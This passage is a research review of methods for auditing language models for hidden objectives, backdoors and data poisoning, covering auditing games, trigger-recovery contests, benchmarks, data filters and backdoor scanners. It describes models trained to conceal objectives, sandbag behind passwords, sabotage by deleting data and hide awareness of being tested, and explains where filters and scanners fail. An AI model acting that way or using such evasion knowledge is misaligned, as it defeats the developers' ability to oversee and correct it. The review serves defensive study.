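*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game that much of the later work builds on. The model's hidden objective was to give whatever answers it predicted a reward model would score highly, even when the high score was a mistake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how to plant this objective in Claude Haiku 3.5. The model first trained on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, to potentially harmful ones, such as penalising advice to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide its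 reason for doing so, which meant an auditor could notice a bias without discovering the objective behind it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. With so few teams, the true success rate could be from about 19% to 99%.

AI agents can repeat the same game as often as necessary because they can start afresh, whereas people know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its activations. The agent found the motive in 13% of single runs. Running many agents and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent.

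Much of this success depended on access to the training data. Anthropic found that a search engine for the training data and tools for interpreting activations were key. One of the interpretation tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one that was not. The autoencoder may therefore have been an indirect way of searching the training data.

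Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a tool without this dependence. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation $h$ in words, and another learns to reconstruct $h$ from the description $z$ alone. Training makes the error

$$\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

as small as possible, so the description has to contain useful information about the activation. In a typical successful run, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions that called this a known bias of reward models. Agents with this tool could find the motive without any training data. However, some descriptions contained false details, so an auditor has to check them in other ways. The tool also started as a copy of the audited model, whose weights already contained what it had learned from the invented documents.

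Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access assumed that the problem had started in post-training and mostly searched there, but the invented documents were in the pretraining data.

### Competitions to recover triggers

Earlier competitions set a narrower task. The payload was known, and participants had to work out the trigger.

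In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the organisers fine-tuned a language model to produce 100 fixed texts, each in response to ten different triggers. Participants received all the texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the scoring. For each text, with planted triggers $Y$ and a participant's guesses $X$, the score was

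$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{x\in X}\text{BLEU}(x,y),$$

where BLEU measures from 0 to 1 how many words and phrases two texts share. The best methods scored about 0.16. This doesn't mean that they recovered 16% of the triggers, since sentences drawn at random from a similar distribution to the known triggers scored about as well.

Participants did much better at finding strings that made the model produce the right text, but most of these were triggers that nobody had planted. An auditor who finds a strange input that causes bad behaviour has therefore found a real weakness, but not necessarily evidence of poisoning.

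A later contest had better results. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, each with a different trigger that made it obey harmful requests. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the preference data to make the backdoors strong. Participants could test a guess at a trigger by adding it to harmful requests and scoring the answers with a reward model.

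Lower scores mean more harmful answers. The total score across the five models fell from 12.0 with no trigger to −37.7 with the planted triggers. The winning team reached −33.4, or 91% of that drop, while five of the 12 teams achieved less than a quarter of it. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. For one model, the winners found a string that worked better than the planted trigger but shared no tokens with it.

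The two best teams compared the five models, which had all started from the same model. A trigger's tokens appear unusually often in its model's poisoned data, so training changes their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) more than usual. For four of the models, this let the teams cut a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates, which reduced the number of possible five-token triggers from about $3\times10^{22}$ to less than a billion. Rando and colleagues point out that a real auditor is unlikely to have several otherwise identical models with different backdoors. The organisers had also revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

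### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single game is little evidence of which auditing methods work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, using four training methods for each behaviour. They trained half of the models on conversations that showed the behaviour and half on documents that described it. The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either good examples alone or both good and bad examples.

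One behaviour is itself a form of data poisoning. The model hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes it is writing synthetic data.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with each model and, in most tests, use one additional tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool.

| Additional tool | Share of audits that found the behaviour |
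|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

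Nearly all the improvement came from the helper, a second language model that wrote many varied prompts. Without the helper, the agent never tried raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could have. Some tools made the agent's results worse. For example, a model pushed towards honesty often reported faults that it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

Results depended even more on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group, models trained on documents and then on good examples of not confessing. In the hardest group, models trained on conversations and then on both good and bad examples, it found 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent did especially well on the easiest group when it had the models continue raw text, finding 86.6% of the behaviours,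 probably because those models had learned their behaviour from raw text.

These rates reflect lenient scoring, because the agent could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be right. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model.

### Petri and three saboteurs

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model plays the users and tools in a simulated situation, and a second model scores how the tested model behaves. Petri's poor result in the table is partly due to its standard scenarios, which focus on high-stakes sabotage and don't cover most of the 14 behaviours.

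For an auditing game at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. The auditing tool Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who usually does such audits then had two hours to judge the five models, and got all of them right. The chance of doing so by random guessing is 1 in 32.

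Petri's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had nearly always flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts of the other two, but the averages obscured this. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2, the average rises only from 2 to 2.08. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

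The test was fairly easy, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. They also sabotaged some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Petri more chances to catch them.

### False alarms on clean models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The red team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three benign models to have odd but irrelevant habits, such as using double negatives. The auditors knew that some of the five might be sandbagging and had to decide which.

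After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, the auditors classified one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and mistook all three benign models for sandbaggers. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. The benign models looked suspicious because of their odd habits.

In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the benign models too. The auditors found the sandbagger they had missed earlier but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by accusing all five. Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at identifying the sandbaggers. Training on tests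 where the models weren't sandbagging did not help.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured false alarms more systematically. They considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to detect malicious jobs before anyone uses the resulting models. Their agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could inspect the training data and question both the original and the fine-tuned model before giving each job a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of eight attacks and five benign datasets. Each training example in the attacks looked harmless on its own.

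| What the agent could use | Attacks detected with no false alarms | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Data, questions and a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Questioning the model was almost useless on its own, and reading the training data on its own worked much better. The agent did best when it could form a suspicion from the data and then test it on the model. When auditing one attack, for example, it read a few examples written in a cipher, worked out the cipher and used it to ask the fine-tuned model a harmful question.

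The 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on allowing one false alarm. Only 100 audits were of benign datasets, so a 1% false-alarm rate is a single audit, and ruling out that false alarm cuts detection to 6.2%. The adapted safety test without the remaining tools detected slightly fewer attacks but was much less sensitive to the choice of threshold. When agents had only data and questions, combining the findings of ten agents raised detection without false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%.

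Even a 1% false-positive rate could be too high in practice. If one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were malicious, the agent would raise about 18 false alarms for every attack it caught. But some of the alarms had a basis. A model fine-tuned on harmless Kashmiri text refused fewer harmful requests afterwards, so whether it counts as clean depends on whether the company cares about intent or the result.

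The agent was worst at detecting subliminal learning, where the data was only lists of numbers from a misaligned teacher. In a related task from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), auditors read a fine-tuning dataset and predict what surprising behaviour it will cause. They are allowed to answer that there is none, which discourages them from inventing a pattern.

### Constant and conditional behaviour

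An auditor can see a constant behaviour in almost any conversation, but will see a conditional one only if they happen to create the right situation. Suppose a conversation meets the condition with probability $c$, and the model then shows the behaviour with probability $b$. As in the test with 300 prompts, the auditor needs about $3/(cb)$ conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once when $cb$ is small.

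An auditor needs no more than two conversations to catch a model that flatters everyone 90% of the time. If the model flatters only the employees of one company, and one test conversation in 500 involves one of them, the auditor needs about 1,700. If the trigger is a made-up word like "blimrod", the share of test conversations that contain it, $c$, is practically zero, and no realistic number of conversations is enough.

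An auditor may see the planted behaviour without recognising it. One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. A single positive review of a researcher's work looks unremarkable unless the auditor compares it with a review of the same work submitted under another name.

In AuditBench, chat alone reliably exposed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, which appear in ordinary answers, but it rarely exposed favouritism towards Anthropic. When Sheshadri and colleagues had the model write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the auditing agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

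In a second case, the model criticised AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this behaviour once in 16 attempts by chatting with the model, and 15 times when a helper chose the first words of the model's answers. The higher figure is less convincing because the researchers had used the same model while developing their tools.

Both conditions are meaningful, so the model's own writing can hint at them, but an arbitrary trigger may leave no hint. An auditor who has the training data can sometimes find the trigger there, as Egler's agent did when it quoted the exact trigger of one backdoor in its report. But that agent had a fine-tuning dataset small enough for other models to summarise completely. In a pretraining collection, an auditor would have to guess what to search for.

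### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Researchers plant the behaviours in these games, usually by fine-tuning on a large amount of very similar data. This could make the behaviours easier to find than ones that arise by accident or that a real attacker plants.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested whether an AI agent could identify the subject of fine-tuning in 33 models with planted facts, preferences and other traits. They ran each model on 10,000 random web texts before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in its activations on the first few tokens. The average change revealed the planted trait even though the texts were unrelated to it. An agent that had this information and could ask five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the information,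 an agent that could ask 50 questions identified it for 39%.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade was no better than the grade for naming the broad subject. Normal chat training also left little or no trace. Methods that look for such traces will therefore probably do worse on a poisoned model than on these test models, because when an attacker controls a small part of a dataset, the rest of it already dilutes the poisoned text. However, mixing in ordinary text also weakened the planted facts, so dilution can make the attack less effective.

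Similarly, the AuditBench models trained on conversations, half of which were ordinary chats, were harder to audit than those trained only on documents about the behaviour. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the ordinary chats may not be the cause.

Some features of the games make the auditor's job harder than it might be in reality. Sheshadri's team trained its models to resist questioning, which an attacker who only publishes web pages could not do. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models could sandbag without reasoning about it. A model that developed sandbagging by itself might write out its reasoning, which an auditor could read, or it might adapt to the audit and be even harder to catch.

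Another way to check realism is to audit behaviour that nobody planted for a test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used Qwen3 models, which have learned facts about some politically sensitive subjects but have also learned to conceal them. Choosing the first words of the model's answer was among the most effective ways to elicit those facts, as it was in AuditBench, and the best techniques also worked on larger open models. This suggests that some results from planted behaviours also apply to behaviours that weren't planted. But the researchers knew which facts were being concealed, and an auditor usually doesn't.

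Anthropic has also traced an accidental fault to its training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's activations into words, the model appeared to be treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This led them to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. The effect resembles the German payload in the "blimrod" example. The case shows that auditors can find the cause of a strange behaviour once they have noticed it, but it doesn't show how many other behaviours they missed.

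Models can also recognise an audit. On 10 of 16 standard tests, the same tool found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those 10 tests, its output never mentioned this. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the simulated situations more realistic. These should help against a model that hides its behaviour on purpose, but they would do little against an ordinary backdoor, which stays hidden because the trigger is missing.

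None of these games used a model poisoned with a few hundred documents among billions. The closest was one of Egler's attacks, in which 1% of a fine-tuning dataset was malicious. The agent tended to miss the attack when it looked at only a few examples, but detected it when other models summarised the entire dataset first.

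## How well data filters and model scans perform

An auditor can spend hours on a single model, but a developer with a billion documents or a website that hosts thousands of models needs automatic checks. Two numbers describe a check's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned items it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items it flags by mistake.

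### Ten million false alarms

Suppose a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, and a filter has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches about 237 of the poisoned documents and lets about a dozen through. It also flags ten million clean documents. If $\pi$ is the poison share, the proportion of flagged documents that really are poisoned is

$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}},$$

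which here is about one in 42,000.

The filter could still be useful if the developer deletes everything it flags. Losing 1% of the data is little by the standards of web filtering. In the pipeline that *Supernova* (2025) describes, near-duplicates alone made up about 15% of the documents, and a safety filter removed another 3%. The dozen poisoned documents that got through would probably be too few to matter, since 100 failed to plant even a gibberish backdoor. To get 250 past the filter, an attacker would have to get 5,000 into the collection.

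However, the filter can't show whether anyone has attacked the dataset, because it would flag about ten million documents either way. Reading them at one per minute would take a person more than 80 years of full-time work. Running a second, equally accurate filter on the flagged documents would leave 100,000 clean and 226 poisoned ones, and a third would leave 1,000 clean and 214 poisoned. This works only if the filters make unrelated mistakes, so it would fail if they all looked for odd wording.

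Fine-tuning data is much easier to check. If 250 of Olmo 3's 2.1 million fine-tuning examples were poisoned, the same filter would flag about 21,000 clean examples, which a small team could read in a few weeks.

The 95% in this example is hypothetical. A real filter's true positive rate depends on the attack, and an attacker who knows the filter can write documents that pass it.

### Duplicates and surprising text

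Deduplication removes near-identical documents, so an attacker has to write many different documents instead of copying one. Language models make that easy. When Graf and colleagues added a deduplication filter to their test of planted web comments, it did not change how many comments survived, because the filter compared whole pages and each comment was on a different page.

Developers also don't always deduplicate across the whole dataset. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of Portuguese language models, deduplicated each Common Crawl snapshot separately, so a poisoned page that stayed online could enter the data once per snapshot.

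A perplexity filter removes text that a language model predicts poorly. The *Supernova* pipeline rejected documents above the 85th percentile of perplexity. Such a filter would probably catch the documents in the best-known poisoning experiment, which found that 250 documents are enough to poison a model. Most of their text was random tokens, which makes them unusually easy to filter. The filter would be much less likely to catch the fluent technical prose that taught agents to run an attacker's command. Liang's team tried a similar detector on synthetic data, and it missed most payloads that a model had blended into the text.

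### Faulty code in the right format

*Anti-AI in the Wild* tested public filters on the output of tools that opponents of AI use. In a manual review, 66.5% of code samples from Poison Fountain, one such tool, contained invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic. The filters used for StarCoder2, an open family of programming models, passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

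The filters flagged 6.4% of Poison Fountain files (the true positive rate) and 5.0% of other files (the false positive rate), so they barely distinguished between them. If 1% of a collection came from Poison Fountain, filtering would reduce its share only to 0.985%. The filters check a file's structure and format, which are correct in the faulty code.

The researchers also tested text from crawler tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. A trivial formatting change raised the share of this text that passed the filters from 16.4% to 91.9%. A low pass rate can therefore be due more to an attacker's carelessness than to the filter's effectiveness.

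Some of this material is already in public collections. Common Crawl holds 564 different documents from three sites that run such tools, and FineWeb, the filtered web collection used in the agent experiments, contains one tarpit page. These amounts are tiny, and the page in FineWeb doesn't show that any model has changed. Running code against tests would be a better check than looking at its format, but most code on the web has no suitable tests.

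### Review by a language model

A language model could in principle detect a false claim or a suspicious instruction, because it can process the meaning of text, but screening training data this way takes a lot of computation. Processing a token takes about a third as much computation as training a model of the same size on it, so screening the whole pretraining collection with a model as large as the one being trained would add about a third to the computation needed for pretraining.

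To avoid running a large model on every document, developers have it label a sample and train a small model to imitate it. *Tucano 2 Cool* used a model with 32 billion weights to grade 700,000 documents for educational quality and toxicity. Small classifiers trained on those grades reached F1 scores of 0.79 for quality and 0.70 for toxicity when choosing between two grades. F1 combines the share of target documents found with the share of flags that are correct, so a classifier with 70% on both would score 0.70. These scores measure agreement with the large model, so they don't account for the large model's mistakes. Poison should be harder to recognise than toxic text, because an attacker can make it look ordinary.

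Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a large model to read in full. Doing so helped in some audits of fine-tuning jobs, but the model can't find what isn't visible in the examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that hidden preferences passed between model families, depended on the share of poisoned data, and survived every data-level filter they tried.

### Trusted sources and signed records

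A developer can restrict who supplies the data instead of judging its content. A digital signature on each file would stop somebody from tampering with a dataset between the supplier and the developer, but it would not stop a contractor who signs their own poisoned examples. The signature still helps in that case, because a developer who finds one bad example can remove everything from the same supplier.

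Few web pages carry signatures, and relying only on known publishers would exclude most of the Common Crawl text that models like Olmo 3 depend on.

Records of the data also don't prove what happened during training. *PoTS* (2025, "Proof-of-Training-Steps") proposes that an auditor repeat some of the claimed training steps and check whether the weights change as they should. If the trainer secretly added a poisoned step, the weights won't match. The model's final layer was very sensitive to poisoned batches, and including a few more layers (3.7% of the weights in one model) greatly improved detection. The number of hidden steps affected detection more than the amount of poison in each.

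This method is designed to catch a dishonest trainer. If the poison is in the declared dataset, the auditor will repeat the poisoned step, get the same weights and find nothing wrong.

### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a behaviour. The most direct method would be to remove each example in turn and retrain, but that takes far too much computation. It could also mislead when the data is poisoned. If 250 documents plant a backdoor, 249 probably do too, so each would look harmless on its own.

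Researchers therefore rank the examples with an estimate that needs less compute, then test them as a group. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes such a test in *Probe based data attribution*. OLMo 2 models had developed a harmful behaviour during preference training without anyone planting it. The researchers ranked the preference pairs, then deleted the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and trained the model again. Retraining tests whether the pairs caused the behaviour, which a ranking alone can't show. Goodfire points out that existing benchmarks for attribution use deliberately poisoned data. Such data suits the study of attacks, but planted examples tend to resemble one another, which probably makes them easier to trace than the causes of an accidental fault.

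Outsiders could do this work only because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes Olmo's data and intermediate models. Attribution also has to start from a behaviour somebody has noticed, so it can't find a backdoor that has never been triggered.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to predict a model's behaviour before preference training begins. They run both answers in each pair through a model and use a sparse autoencoder to identify the concepts in them. Let $u_i$ measure how much more a concept appears in the preferred answer of pair $i$ than in the rejected one. For a group $B$ of similar pairs, the score is

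$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{i\in B}[u_i]-\mathbb{E}_{i\notin B}[u_i].$$

A high score predicts that training will strengthen the concept when the model answers questions like those in $B$. Subtracting the average for the other pairs removes general differences, such as preferred answers being longer.

Bhalla and colleagues used Olmo 3's preference data, which has about 260,000 pairs, to test how well their method predicts changes in a model. Its predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the model changed across broad concepts ($R^2=0.9$), but 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. They attribute the lower figure partly to the small size of many prompt groups, which each made up only about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs. A small attack would therefore be in the range where the method predicts less well.

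The method found faults that nobody had planted. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes pairs that rewarded a model for answering harmful requests presented as fiction, giving invented links, and flattering people who asked nonsensical physics questions. Correcting the data or the training restored the model's resistance to the harmful requests, but only partly fixed the invented links and the flattery.

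To test the method on poisoned data, the researchers altered 5% of the fine-tuning data and 5% of the preference data to teach a harmless trait. One version of the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. Four countermeasures, such as penalising the trait during training, greatly reduced this trait and four others. Deleting individual tokens worked less well for traits such as cheerfulness, which aren't confined to a few words. None of the traits had a trigger, and the researchers already knew what to remove because they built these countermeasures from separate examples of each trait.

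### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

If poisoned data gets past the filters, a defender has to look for signs of it in the finished model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the data used to poison them.

The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. The model often reproduces fragments of its fine-tuning data, including poisoned examples with the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in this output and scores each candidate $x$ by

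$$L(x)=\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}},$$

averaged over a few test prompts, where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights chosen in advance. The first term is low if the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is low if the candidate makes the output more predictable, and the third is low if it makes the model's normal answer unlikely. A real trigger should do all of these, so the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

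The main test used 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence whenever a certain marker appeared. The scanner detected 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. One of those five triggers looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

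Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with two other scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on four groups of models with the hostile sentence. BAIT, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, tries to reconstruct a fixed payload. ICLScan tests how easily examples in a prompt can give a model a temporary backdoor.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
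| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Both competing methods did worse than in their own papers, even though ICLScan was given the exact payload, which it needs to detect anything. Results reported only by a method's inventors, including Microsoft's, may therefore be too optimistic.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few models to rule out a false positive rate as high as 21%. Suppose the rate is 1%, and a website hosts 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors. The scanner would find about nine of the ten and raise about 100 false alarms. Staff could manage that number by testing each suspected trigger directly.

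The larger problem is that the backdoors were so strong. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the hostile sentence were poisoned, all with the same trigger and payload, so the models unsurprisingly memorised them. A few hundred web documents among billions would leave a much fainter trace. They also wouldn't come after the markers that the scanner uses to extract poisoned text. Deduplication might weaken the trace further. *Tucano 2 Cool* cites earlier work in which deduplication made models reproduce memorised text ten times less often.

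The scanner isn't told the payload, but its last step uses one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a different kind of payload might need a new measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs, and recommends it as one defence among several. The scanner can't check models available only through an online service. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model.

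### Searching for a trigger

Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger the attacker intended, which helps scanners find them. In the smallest model that Microsoft tested, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that different trigger words could produce harmful answers, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. But an attacker can teach the model to react only to the exact trigger by adding examples to the poisoned data that pair similar phrases with normal answers.

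In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion weights and clean models for comparison. The defender knows the payload but has no training data and no clean copy of the suspect model. Gradient-based search methods never recovered the planted trigger, but they found other strings that made the model misbehave, as many teams had in the earlier trigger competitions.

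A simple look-up did better. It added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first wherever the backdoor worked well. However, Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list. The look-up also requires about 3.6 million answers per model, and would require 86 billion for a trigger made of two tokens from the same list. The researchers conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but that a model is suspicious if many different strings can subvert it.

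The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that defenders have to know what payload they are looking for, because a search for any conditional behaviour would also flag countless harmless ones, such as answering in Spanish when asked. Khaddaj's proof showed that a defender has to assume something, but it needn't be the payload. Microsoft's scanner relies on an assumption about how the trigger affects the model.

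Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger such as a particular year. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A trigger's effects are much easier to recognise if the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German, much like the "blimrod" example. Features inside the models separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't always control the switch, so turning them off may not remove the backdoor.

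### Comparison with a clean model

A defender who has the model from before fine-tuning can compare its activations with those of the suspect model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this on 33 models. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game and one expressed a love of cats. The comparison revealed the general subject of the fine-tuning much better than its content. An agent that used it worked out much of the detail for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for an agent that could only chat. Adding one unrelated document for every ten in the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker, and in one model they disappeared.

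Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, don't need the original model. They take another model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger it never sees. For a new prompt $x$, they add up the gap between suspect and copy over all layers,

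$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert,$$

where $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$. A large gap suggests that the prompt is close to a trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on backdoors triggered by subjects, writing styles and fixed strings, and on models with censorship, sandbagging and reward hacking. It ranked 518 groups of prompts, and a score of 1 meant that the most relevant groups came first. Scores for the backdoors ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. The lowest was for the fixed marker that Microsoft's scanner handles well. A broad set of prompts may include subjects related to a trigger subject, but an arbitrary string has no related subjects to include. The researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers, so a defender who chose prompts without knowing the triggers might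 do worse.

When they searched one of their own backdoored models for memorised poison, as Microsoft's scanner does, they found only weak evidence of it, so the two methods seem to suit different triggers.

### Training the backdoor away

A developer can also train every model against backdoors without first checking which ones have them. False alarms then don't matter, but the training costs money and may damage the model. Ordinary clean training is unreliable because some backdoors in the pretraining experiments survived it or even became more effective. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which, like BEEAR, works on a model's activations and doesn't require knowing the trigger. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily confirm that the backdoor is gone.

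### Easy tests

Most of these defences have faced attacks that were easier to detect than a careful attacker's would be.

| Defence | Attacks in the test | What made the test easier |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-data analysis (Bhalla and colleagues) | Goblins and four other traits | 5% of the data was poisoned, and the researchers knew the traits they were removing |
| Microsoft's scanner | A hostile sentence or insecure code after a fixed trigger | About half of the examples were poisoned |
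| Token look-up (*ToxScreen*) | Changed refusals, sentiment or safety labels | Most models had 10% poison, and the trigger was on the list |
| Activation differences (*Narrow Finetuning*) | False facts, bad advice, secret words and a love of cats | The data was narrow, and the behaviours had no hidden trigger |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Backdoors, censorship, sandbagging and reward hacking | Some test prompts were deliberately close to the triggers |

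Hughes and colleagues cite earlier work in which detection depended heavily on how intensively the model had been poisoned, so these advantages could explain much of the success. None of the scans was tested on a model with a few hundred poisoned documents in its pretraining data.

### Matching defences to attackers

Filters are still the most practical defence against attackers who publish web pages, because the developer can delete a lot of suspicious text without losing much. They work best on gibberish and copies. For fluent text, limiting how much any one site can contribute would probably help more than adding another quality filter, since the attacker would then need many sites. Delaying or randomising when pages are collected, as Carlini's team proposed for Wikipedia, makes short-lived edits less useful to an attacker.

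A language model can read all of a contractor's examples because there are few of them, and signed records let the developer remove a whole delivery. Preference-data analysis is worth adding for payloads without a trigger, such as a bias towards one company. For a narrow task, partition and vote can guarantee that a limited number of bad examples won't change the answer, whatever those examples contain.

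An altered copy of a well-known model is easier to catch because anyone can compare the file with the official release, which takes little effort and produces almost no false positives. If the publisher trained the model from scratch, there is no official version to compare it with, and a scan is the main option. Microsoft's scanner suits fixed triggers with fixed payloads, while activation matching is better for triggers based on a subject.

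Insiders can get around most of these checks because they may know how the filters work or be able to switch them off. Signing logs and repeating training steps work best against insiders, provided that someone other than the insider keeps the logs and repeats the steps.
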